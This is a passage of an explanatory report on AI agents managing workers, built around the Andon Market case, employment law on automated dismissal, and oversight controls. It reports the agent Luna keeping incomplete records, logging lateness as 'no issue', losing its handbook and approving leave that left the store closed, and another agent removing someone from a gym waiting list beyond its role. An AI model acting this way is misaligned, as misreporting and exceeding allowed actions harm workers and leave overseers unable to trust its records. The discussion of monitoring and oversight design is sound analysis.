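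The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at the state minimum wage. A court can add punitive damages and legal fees, which would matter more to a large employer. Even so, a company that ignored the law when dismissing one worker from a small shop would risk very little unless the Labor Commissioner pursued the case.

### American rules that already apply

California's Civil Rights Council rules on automated systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes. They apply the state's discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The rules cover the kind of decision Andon Labs made in July. For example, if the worker had been late because of a disability, the company might have had to adjust the working hours.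 Nobody outside the company knows whether it asked about a disability.

The state privacy agency's rules apply to larger businesses when automated technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Those already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European one and more demanding than corroboration under SB 947. An employer that fails it must notify workers beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

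A further rule for warehouses addresses the kind of tracking that Amazon used. According to a California Senate committee's summary of existing law, an employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time for toilet breaks, including the walk there and back. The rule applies whether a manager or a machine detected the missed quota, because it regulates the quota itself, which is sometimes more useful than regulating who applies it.

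An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination in hiring, discipline or discharge, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. It doesn't require a person to take part in the decision. A dismissal like the one at Andon Market would be lawful there if the workers knew about Luna's role and the result wasn't discriminatory. New York City has required independent bias audits since 2023, but only for some automated tools used in hiring and promotion.

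### Why the employer answers for the agent

The law treats an AI agent as a tool the employer uses, so the employer is responsible for its mistakes. SB 947 defines an employer as a person who directly or indirectly controls someone's wages, hours or working conditions. Andon Labs would meet that definition even if its staff had never spoken to the worker, because it put Luna in charge of all three.

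In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong information it had given a customer about ticket refunds. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The same reasoning applies easily to an agent that tells a worker they may take Friday off.

Suppliers can also become liable. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to continue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells recruiting software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. If the theory succeeds, workers will be able to sue the supplier as well, and the employer will remain responsible.

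Liability also doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing, so Andon Labs could owe extra pay for Luna's seven-day working week even if its staff had never seen the rota. California requires an employer to pay all outstanding wages immediately on dismissal, and if it wilfully delays, it can owe up to 30 further days' pay. An employer could therefore risk this penalty if its agent recommends a dismissal but forgets the final pay.

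### What at-will employment leaves open

In California, as in nearly all American states, employment without a fixed term is normally at will, meaning either side can end it at any time, for any lawful reason or none. The missing written warning at Andon Market therefore doesn't by itself make the dismissal illegal. The employer mainly has to avoid unlawful reasons, such as discrimination or retaliation for complaining about unpaid wages.

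Luna's handbook complicates this a little, because California courts can find an implied promise not to dismiss without good cause in an employer's written policies, usual practice and statements to the worker. The courts consider evidence such as a handbook that sets out warnings before dismissal, or months of friendly replies to late arrivals. It probably makes no difference that a language model wrote the handbook and replies, since Andon Labs let Luna speak for the company. But a signed contract stating that the job is at will normally defeats such a claim, and the worker's short time in the job, only a few months, also weakens it.

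SB 947 doesn't change the at-will rule. An employer can't use an agent's output without corroborating it, but it can still dismiss the worker on a manager's own judgement or without giving a reason. The law regulates how an employer may use the AI and does not address whether the worker deserved to lose the job.

In Sweden, by contrast, an employer needs objective reasons to dismiss someone once a trial period of up to six months has ended. Repeated lateness that continues despite warnings can be one. A dismissal for reasons relating to the worker personally may generally not rest solely on events that the employer has known about for more than two months, so an agent that doesn't report a problem can leave the employer unable to act on it. If Mona had logged a worker's late arrivals in spring as "no issue" and the worker had been punctual since June, Andon Labs could hardly dismiss the worker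 for them in September. The company might argue that only the agent had known, but this would be hard to defend because it had put the agent in charge of the staff.

### What employers and unions argue

Employers' lawyers mostly object to the breadth and overlap of these laws. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, points out that SB 947 covers far more than products sold as AI, applies to employers of any size, and adds to existing rules. The complaint about overlap is fair, because a large California employer will soon have to apply three different sets of rules to one decision. SB 947 partly reduces the overlap by exempting employers who follow its notice rules from similar notice requirements under other state laws, though not from the privacy agency's.

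In Europe, the dispute is mainly about cost and uncertainty. The Platform Work Directive also presumes that platform workers are employees when the platform directs and controls them. In Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, lawyers from the employer-side firm Littler warn of a wave of claims over employment status and note that member states may define platforms differently. Human Rights Watch says employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. It wants the Commission to refuse, and argues that each month of delay means more low pay and arbitrary deactivations. The two sides are partly addressing different provisions, because a platform could agree to let a human decide every deactivation and still oppose the presumption of employment.

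Unions see SB 947 as a start. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, called it a clear example for other states. McNerney argues that automated systems are prone to "errors, bias, and misjudgments" and that nobody should lose a job because of one. Gig workers arguably needed this protection most, but ITPro reports that the legislature removed them from the bill.

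Unions gained some bargaining power from SB 947, because a collective agreement can waive the law, but only if it does so explicitly and itself protects workers from algorithmic management. An employer that wants to avoid the law's notices therefore has a reason to negotiate, and a union could ask in return for protections that the legislature left out, such as a conversation with the worker before any decision or human review of rotas. The three people Luna hired would have needed a union before they could bargain for these protections in this way.

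## Oversight arrangements and the failures each one catches

Sign-off can stop a wrong recommendation, but it can't reveal a problem the agent never raised. In software, sign-off is usually a hard stop, and Zhao and colleagues describe mandatory approval as a constraint on execution that an agent cannot bypass, whatever it concludes. This applies only when the agent tries to do something that needs approval. Luna, for example, could send a late worker a friendly reply without asking anyone.

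Let *r* be the share of due warnings that the agent proposes, and *f* the share of those proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Workers then receive a share *r*(1 − *f*) of due warnings. A perfect reviewer, with *f* = 0, can only raise this share to *r*. If the agent proposes one due warning in ten, at least nine in ten never go out, however good the reviewer is.

Agents do report some problems without being asked. In Andon Market's post, written in Luna's voice, Luna immediately reports a broken checkout tool to its Board. A broken tool stops the agent from finishing a task, but a worker's lateness doesn't once the agent has agreed to open the shop later. Luna also promises in the post to work with an underperforming employee before considering dismissal, as a good manager would, but that promise doesn't include a date for checking anyone's record.

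More authority wouldn't have helped either. In a commentary on the case, Alex Goryachev writes that Luna had the policy, the shift records and the authority to act on both. He slightly overstates what Luna had, because it had lost track of the handbook and kept incomplete records, but he is right that nothing prevented it from acting.

Many of the useful controls predate AI agents. Acas, Britain's public advisory service on workplace disputes, publishes a code of practice on discipline, and employment tribunals can adjust compensation by up to 25% if either side unreasonably fails to follow it. The code doesn't apply in San Francisco or Stockholm, but it is a good starting point because its steps deal with mistakes that both human managers and AI agents make.

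### Finding what the agent missed

A timekeeping counter outside the model compares each clock-in with the rota and counts late arrivals over the past 30 days. On the third late arrival, it alerts both the agent and a named person. This catches cases where the agent loses count or fails to record late arrivals, such as the eleven that Luna passed over, according to TechFeed. The person can step in if the agent is too accommodating to act.

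The counter costs very little, since a spreadsheet can do the sum. False alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose a reliable full-time worker is late for one shift in 20, at random, and works 21 shifts in 30 days. That worker would reach three late arrivals in about 8% of such periods. A shop with three such workers would get about three alerts a year, and a warehouse with 2,500 would get more than 200 a month. An alert should therefore prompt a conversation with the worker, and someone who has heard the reason should decide whether to give a warning.

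A counter fails if the rota is wrong or if two workers swap shifts without telling anyone. It also fails if it counts only unexcused lateness and the agent excuses everyone. The employer can avoid this last failure by recording lateness and excuses in separate columns, so that someone still notices a worker with ten excused late arrivals.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. It advises employers to define a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive means and tell workers about the monitoring. Logging two timestamps per shift is much easier to justify under that advice than filming people all day.

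The software can address a lost rule by loading the current attendance policy into the context window at every staff review, which takes up a few hundred words of the window. Business2Community, a trade site that drew six practices from the Andon Market case, recommends checking that a system can still retrieve and apply its rules. A tester could give the agent a made-up case of a worker with three unexcused late arrivals and see whether it considers a warning.

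The tests with simulated customers showed that an agent can load a policy and still not follow it. The loaded text may also be wrong. An agent that can tighten its own phone rules, as Luna did, can also soften an attendance rule. A person should approve changes to the handbook, and the software should keep the old versions, because a worker should be judged by the rule that applied at the time.

A policy that loads at every review has no effect if no review starts. To prevent this, the software could start a review each Monday, load every worker's 30-day record, and require the agent to choose no action, a talk or a warning for each person and give a reason. Someone could then check a written decision even when the agent takes no action. On average, weekly reviews find a problem three or four days after it crosses the threshold, which is well within the Acas code's requirement to act without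 unreasonable delay.

Scheduled reviews fail when the answers become a habit, and an agent like Luna could easily write "no issue" every Monday. Monthly reviews can also miss a peak in the rolling total. A worker may reach three late arrivals early in the month but have only two in the total by the day of the review, so the software should show the highest total since the last review as well as the current one.

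A reviewer therefore needs to sample cases where the agent did nothing. The sample has to come from the time clock or another outside record, because the agent's log may leave out the cases that matter. Suppose the reviewer reads a random 10% of the late arrivals that led to no action. After a given worker's first three, the chance that the reviewer has seen at least one is 27% (1 − 0.9³). After 17, that chance is 83%, but the chance of having seen two or more, enough to suggest a pattern, is only about 52%.

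Sampling workers makes more sense than sampling messages. In a shop with three employees, a manager could read a full month of one employee's messages each week and cover everyone in three weeks. One drawback is the loss of privacy, since the manager will come across messages about illnesses and family trouble that have nothing to do with the check. A large employer would have to use the counter to choose most of the cases and add a small random sample to find problems the counter can't detect.

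### Checking a recommendation

When an agent recommends a warning or a dismissal, the reviewer needs to know what led to the recommendation. A prompt record lists, in order, every message people sent the agent about the worker and the agent's answer to each. Business2Community advises employers to record when staff tell a system to reassess someone, because such prompts can influence the result.

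Andon Labs had logs of this kind, which is how outsiders learned of the leading question. Such logs protect a worker only if someone reads them before approving the dismissal. They also have to include the standing instructions and the notes that the software loaded, or a manager could use those to pressure the software instead. Reviewers can't tell from the logs how much a leading prompt affected the decision. To measure that, they would have to replay the case with different wording.

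The reviewer also needs a case file with the evidence, the rule, the prior steps and the alternatives. For lateness, the evidence would be the scheduled and actual times of each shift. Each prior step would need a date, the name of the person who took it and a note of what they told the worker. At Andon Market, the file would have needed these details for the "formal conversations", which would have been the strongest ground for dismissal. If nobody could supply a date, the reviewer would have seen that it was missing.

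A language model can fill every field of a form with plausible text, so the file should link to the original clock-in records and letters. Preparing the file might take an hour, which is reasonable for a dismissal but excessive for a shift swap.

For recruitment, Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn the AI Act's technical requirements into a checklist of guiding questions. They leave empirical evaluation to future work. They also warn that a company building on another company's model may be unable to get the technical information needed to answer such questions, which makes oversight harder for the employer at the end of the chain. For example, a shop owner could have a complete file on a worker and still not know why the model recommended dismissal rather than a warning.

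Even a good file needs a reviewer who didn't steer the agent. The reviewer should have sent the agent no messages about the case and ideally record their own view first. Similarly, in misconduct cases, the Acas code calls for one person to investigate and another to hold the disciplinary hearing, where practicable.

The startup investor Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, lists a team of ten, so Andon Labs could have found a colleague who hadn't taken part in the exchange with Luna. But colleagues in a team that small usually know what the founder wants, and a café owner with two employees may have no colleague to ask. An outside adviser would be more independent but would cost money each time.

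### Hearing from the worker

The worker should see the file and have a chance to respond to it before anyone makes a decision. Under the Acas code, the employer tells the worker about the problem in writing, with enough detail to prepare a response, and then holds a meeting. The worker has a legal right to bring a colleague or union representative if the meeting could lead to a formal warning.

Hearing the worker's side before deciding can bring in facts missing from the company's records. The worker may have swapped a shift, found the door locked or been ill. They may also have messages in which their manager wrote that lateness was no problem. The published accounts of Andon Market mention no meeting about the recommendation before staff approved it, so the people who decided may never have heard the worker's side.

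A meeting adds a few days and an uncomfortable hour to the process. It fails when the employer has already decided, or when the worker doesn't trust the person they meet with. Letting the agent take the worker's reply by text message would be a mistake, because an accommodating agent might accept any excuse, and many people would rather not describe a medical condition to software that stores notes.

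Under the Acas code, a manager who wasn't previously involved should hear an appeal against a decision wherever possible. Appeals can correct individual decisions and also improve the system that made them. Researchers studied how Wikipedia's editors debated ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism and sometimes overrules contributors. ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026), but contributors objected to some of its judgements. Its developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it.

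The comparison with employment has limits. An editor can restore a deleted sentence in seconds, while a dismissed worker may go weeks without pay before anyone hears the appeal. Wikipedia's contributors also argued in public and in large numbers, which a worker in a three-person shop can't do. And appeals correct only penalties given wrongly, because nobody appeals when they should have been warned but weren't.

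Few of these controls have had a proper test, as the table shows.

| Control | Error it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counter outside the model | Lost count, missing records | Large employers use such counters; reasoned only for use with an agent |
| Policy loaded at each review | Lost rule | Partly tested: agents with a policy in view still broke it fairly often |
| Reviews on a fixed schedule | No occasion to look | Partly tested: Andon Labs found reminders useful with its vending machines |
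| Sampling of cases without action | Excessive leniency, misleading log entries | Reasoned only |
| Prompt record | Leading prompts | Reasoned only |
| Case file | Skipped steps, unsupported claims | Reasoned only |
| Worker's reply | Missing reasons and context | Standard practice in discipline; reasoned only for use with an agent |
| Reviewer who didn't steer | Approval of one's own suggestion | Indirect: experiments on reviewers, mostly of other decisions |
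| Appeal | Wrongful action that got past the other checks | Observed: platforms later cleared nearly half of 40 deactivated workers in Texas |

### The Andon Market case with the controls in place

Suppose Andon Labs had used all nine controls from the start, with the same agent and the same worker. Nothing would have changed at the first two late arrivals, and Luna's friendly replies would have been fine. The outcome would have changed at the third, which came no later than the ninth shift, because the counter would have alerted Luna and a named person at Andon Labs.

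The next Monday's review would have given Luna the attendance rule and the full record. Luna would probably have proposed a warning, since it did so later after finding the handbook. If it had proposed nothing, the person who received the alert could have asked why.

Someone would have met with the worker before issuing the warning. If the worker had simply overslept, they would have received a clear warning and time to improve, which might have ended the matter.

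But if the worker takes medication that makes early mornings difficult, the count would still be accurate, and every control that relies on it would support a warning the worker doesn't deserve. Under California law, the employer might instead have to consider a later start. Luna's offer to open the shop late would then have been close to right, although Luna didn't know of any such reason. The record would need only a note that lateness up to a certain time is excused, so the diagnosis can stay out of the agent's memory.

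If the worker doesn't mention the medication, the error remains. The counter, the file and an uninvolved reviewer would all give the same result because they rely on the same times. Agreement between controls is therefore weak evidence when they share a source. A manager can reduce this risk by asking an open question about the mornings and explaining that a person will handle the answer, but some workers still won't want to talk about their health.

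If the lateness had continued at the same rate after the warning, the worker would have been late three more times within about four shifts. The case could have come up again by around the thirteenth shift, and the options under Luna's handbook would have included reduced hours and dismissal. The controls might have led to an earlier dismissal than the real one, but the worker would have known about the problem and had a chance to fix it.

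In July, after 17 late arrivals, Andon Labs could also have added only the checks on recommendations. An uninvolved reviewer would then have read that Luna first proposed a verbal warning, that nobody had documented the offline conversations, and that a colleague had asked whether the worker was "the right fit". That record seems to support the final written warning with a two-week improvement plan better than dismissal. The reviewer might still have chosen dismissal because the lateness was so extreme. Good notes of the earlier conversations would have made that choice much easier to defend.

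Some errors remain even with all of these oversight arrangements in place. A lateness counter can't detect snacks charged to the company card. It also counts a 91-minute delay as one late arrival, just as it does a nine-minute delay, so the shop would need a separate alert for very long delays.

### Three positions on delegation

People disagree about how much of this work an agent should do. The table applies the five degrees of delegation to four kinds of decision. People who oppose using AI in staff discipline don't necessarily object to an agent drawing up rotas, so the rota and leave entries in their column are a cautious version of their view.

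| Decision | Keep agents out of discipline | Recommend with sign-off | Decide routine matters alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota | Recommending | Recommending | Carrying out swaps that both workers accept; recommending other changes |
| Leave | Recommending | Recommending | Carrying out when the shift has cover; otherwise recommending |
| Warning | None; a counter alerts a person | Recommending | Recommending |
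| Dismissal | None | Recommending | Recommending |

The best argument for keeping agents out of discipline is that they add little to a count of infractions except an opinion, which depends on the model. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports Andon Labs results in which models had to choose between the interests of employees and those of the business. GLM 5.2 chose the employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose the business 74% of the time. The blog is a weak source and doesn't describe the scenarios. But if differences this large are real, a shop could become much harsher overnight because its owner switched model suppliers, even though nobody had decided to be stricter.

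In a small shop, the savings are also minor. A manager with three employees might give a few warnings a year, and a worker about to get one can reasonably expect to hear it from someone who can answer questions.

Keeping an agent out of discipline is harder than it sounds, because its reply to a late worker's message can excuse the lateness. An employer would have to send every such message to a person, even at seven on a Sunday morning. It could instead let the agent acknowledge the message, arrange cover and add a standard line saying that a manager will decide whether to excuse the lateness.

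Supporters of having agents recommend and people sign off hope to get a careful reading of the file while keeping humans responsible. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami business law review, argues that the law must focus on human involvement when a machine fires someone. Success similarly opposes employers letting AI alone decide pay, discipline and hiring, but accepts AI help with scheduling and routine performance tracking.

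Luna first proposed a verbal warning, which gives this position some support because a busy manager might have done worse. An agent can also give a quiet worker's file as much attention as a favourite's, although nobody has shown that agents do this.

Andon Labs is sceptical of relying on human reviewers, although the company cited human review when it defended the dismissal. It writes in its Y Combinator profile that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and describes its work on AI control, meaning technical measures that limit what an AI can do even if it behaves badly. The reviewer experiments support part of that scepticism. But if human review adds little safety, an employer has as much reason to delegate less as to remove the reviewer. Technical controls can stop an agent from sending an unapproved dismissal letter, but they can't establish whether a manager really warned someone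 in the stockroom in May.

The case for letting agents settle routine matters is strongest for shift swaps. Two workers who have agreed on a swap want a quick answer, often in the evening, and the manager can usually undo a mistake before the shift starts. Having to sign off on every swap would also take up attention that a reviewer needs for warnings.

Luna's decisions on leave and hours show why a request isn't routine just because the worker wants it. According to LobsterBlog, the agents approved seven requests that came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. Luna also let an employee work every day in May to save for a car. It later wrote, perceptively, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one," but this came too late to prevent the mistake.

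The scheduling software should therefore enforce the limits, so that an agent can't decide to ignore them. The software could reject any change that leaves a shift empty, schedules someone for a seventh day in a row or removes a shift from a worker who hasn't agreed. The Next Web mentions an agent that took a person off a gym's waiting list in Australia because the booking system's interface allowed it. If a scheduling system lets an agent delete a colleague's shift, the same thing could happen there, and the colleague could lose wages.

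Rota changes can also be disciplinary. Luna's handbook lists reduced hours as a penalty for repeated lateness, so an agent that can freely cut shifts can punish a worker without proposing a warning. It may do so unintentionally, since giving fewer shifts to someone who is often late looks like sensible planning. An employer that lets an agent arrange shift swaps alone should therefore treat a cut in someone's hours like a warning, with a file, a chance for the worker to reply, and a person who decides.
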